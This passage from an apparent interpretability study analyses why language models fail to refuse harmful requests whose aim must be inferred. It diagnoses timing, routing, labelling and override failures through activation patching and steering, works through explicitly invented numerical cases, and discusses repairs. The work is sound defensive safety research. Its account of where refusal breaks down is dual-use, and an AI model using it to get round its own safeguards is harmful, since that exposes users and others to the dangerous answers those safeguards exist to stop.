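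| Back-patching | May recover | May recover | Recovers if the signal was late | Little effect | Little effect |
| Harmfulness added below the heads | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Little effect | Little effect |
| Harmfulness added above the heads | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Heads' inputs restored | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Little effect |
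| Refusal added | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers if added during writing |

For an override, the copied states and restored inputs belong to the prompt, where the refusal signal is already present. The answer may also begin with a refusal in both versions, so that s is the same in both. In that case, R should be calculated from the share of answers that are still refusals after 20 tokens.

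Only an intervention can distinguish a harm signal that forms too late from one that isn't routed to refusal. Suppose the signal appears at layer 16. A probe can't establish whether that is early enough, because the answer depends on when the rest of the network uses the signal. If adding the signal at layer 12 restores refusal but adding it at layer 18 doesn't, the cutoff lies somewhere between, and the experimenters can narrow it down by testing the intermediate layers.

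A probe can also fail to distinguish a routing failure from an override, because a supposed refusal signal may partly reflect harmful content. Restoring the heads' inputs should make refusal more likely after a routing failure but have little effect after an override.

Composition and labelling, by contrast, have almost the same predicted intervention results, so telling them apart depends on the aim probe. Back-patching can't separate them, because reprocessing might complete the aim if the gap is in composition, or label it if the gap is in labelling.

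If the harm signal is at a token that refusal doesn't read, back-patching may not make the model refuse, because it keeps the signal at the same position. A further test is to copy only the harm component from that token to the end of the request, at an early enough layer, which should make the model refuse.

### A worked case

Suppose experimenters test a 32-layer model on 200 pairs of requests. The heads that help produce refusals are in layers 13 to 16. The average s is 4 for stated harm, −2 for inferred harm, and −4 for each harmless version.

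When harmful intent must be inferred, a probe identifies the request's aim with an AUROC of 0.92 by layer 16. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and requests with stated harmful intent average 5, the harm signal is 0.4 at layer 12, 1.0 at layer 16 and 4.5 at layer 22. Refusal stays low throughout. The model infers the aim and eventually represents it as harmful, so the likely failures are timing (the harm signal forms too late to trigger refusal) and routing (the signal doesn't reach the mechanism that produces refusal).

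Adding harmfulness at layer 12 raises s to 2.2:

R = (2.2 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.70

The other invented results follow from the same calculation.

| Intervention | Score s | R | R in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole states copied at layer 10 | −1.7 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole states copied at layer 15 | 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Back-patching from layer 22 to layer 10 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Harmfulness added at layer 12 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
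| Harmfulness added at layer 20 | −1.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Heads' inputs restored | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Refusal added | 4.6 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

This is a timing failure, meaning that the harm signal forms too late to trigger refusal. Supplying the signal at layer 12 makes the model refuse, so a routing failure is unlikely. Supplying it at layer 20 has little effect, and the model's own signal is still weak at layer 16. Back-patching is the strongest evidence because it restores refusal using only the model's own late state.

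In a second invented model, the average R is 0.45 for back-patching, 0.46 for adding harmfulness at layer 12 and 0.62 for restoring the heads' inputs. These averages could mean that every request partly recovers or that the requests fail in different ways. The experimenters therefore sort the pairs by the harm signal at layer 22, which they measured before intervening. The signal is strong in 120 pairs and near zero in the other 80.

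| Intervention | 120 pairs with a late signal | 80 pairs with no signal | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-patching | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Harmfulness added at layer 12 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Heads' inputs restored | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The 120 pairs show the same timing failure as the first model. The other 80 match no column of the prediction table. Their aim is readable but their harm signal is missing, which suggests a labelling failure. But adding harmfulness hardly restores refusal, so labelling can't be the only fault. Restoring the heads' full inputs does restore refusal, so the heads must depend on something in stated requests besides the harmfulness direction. The 80 pairs therefore have a routing failure as well as a labelling failure.

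When several steps have failed, the readings show where the first failure is, because the signal disappears there. The interventions show where the last one is, because an intervention restores refusal only if every later step works. For the 80 pairs, adding only the missing label would leave the model answering much as before.

### Practical limits

Position is the hardest thing to control when the requests aren't as well matched as those in the library. Equal length and a shared ending let experimenters copy states at the ending without moving them to a different place in the text, but the strongest effect may lie elsewhere. Hu and colleagues aligned 40 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the word that made one of them harmful, then patched three neighbouring layers at a time. Apart from that word itself, patching had the strongest effect at the tokens just after it and a weaker effect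 at the end of the prompt. An inferred aim may have no such word, but experimenters can align the texts on the closest equivalent, the token that completes the aim.

Long texts are also hard to store. A 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per state, at two bytes each, produces about 17 gigabytes of states for one 64,000-token text. Saving only 20 positions reduces this to about 5 megabytes, but could miss the position where the aim forms. It makes sense to start without filler, since most of the gap that Fu and colleagues found was already present without it. But some models, such as GPT-oss-20b, seldom fail unless filler is added.

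Outside researchers can run the full experiment only on models with public weights, though developers of closed models could run it on their own. Models that answer directly are the best starting point, because written reasoning puts different text before the answer in each run, which makes positions harder to align. Yang and colleagues found that an existing reasoning trace helped refusal persist under steering, so the positive control may also be less reliable in a reasoning model.

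The sample should be larger than in most of the earlier work. At a refusal rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 15 points either side with 40 independent requests, and about 7 with 200. Paraphrases of the same aim don't count as independent requests. A mixed result would also split the sample. If 200 pairs divide into groups of 120 and 80, as in the invented case, the interval for the smaller group extends about 11 points either side.

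### From verdict to repair

If the failure is one of composition or timing, that would favour having the model state the user's aim before it answers, as in the intent training of Yeo and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on written safety reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests was 31 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 8 per cent with reasoning, and the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests was 36 per cent and 0.8 per cent. On another set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was only slightly lower with reasoning, at 39 per cent compared with 44. Neither set tested whether the model could infer an aim from separate pieces.

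The natural fix for a labelling failure is to train the model on requests whose harmful aim must be inferred, together with closely matched harmless requests. Without the harmless ones, the model could learn to refuse any request that is split into pieces.

Fixing a routing failure would call for strengthening the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, fine-tunes a model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response. It would help little with a request that never produces a harm signal.

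Fixing an override requires a change that acts while the model writes, such as training it to maintain a refusal or weakening the heads that counteract it. Changing which layers run might also work, but the evidence is weaker. *SafeDepth* describes a small router that chooses the layers for each token. On one test set, a model with this router gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of prompts, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier layer-skipping model and 8 per cent for the ordinary Llama model, which runs every layer.

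The layer where an intervention restores refusal isn't necessarily the layer to train or protect. When Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the transition depth during further harmful training, enough of that training still removed refusals by changing the layers above.
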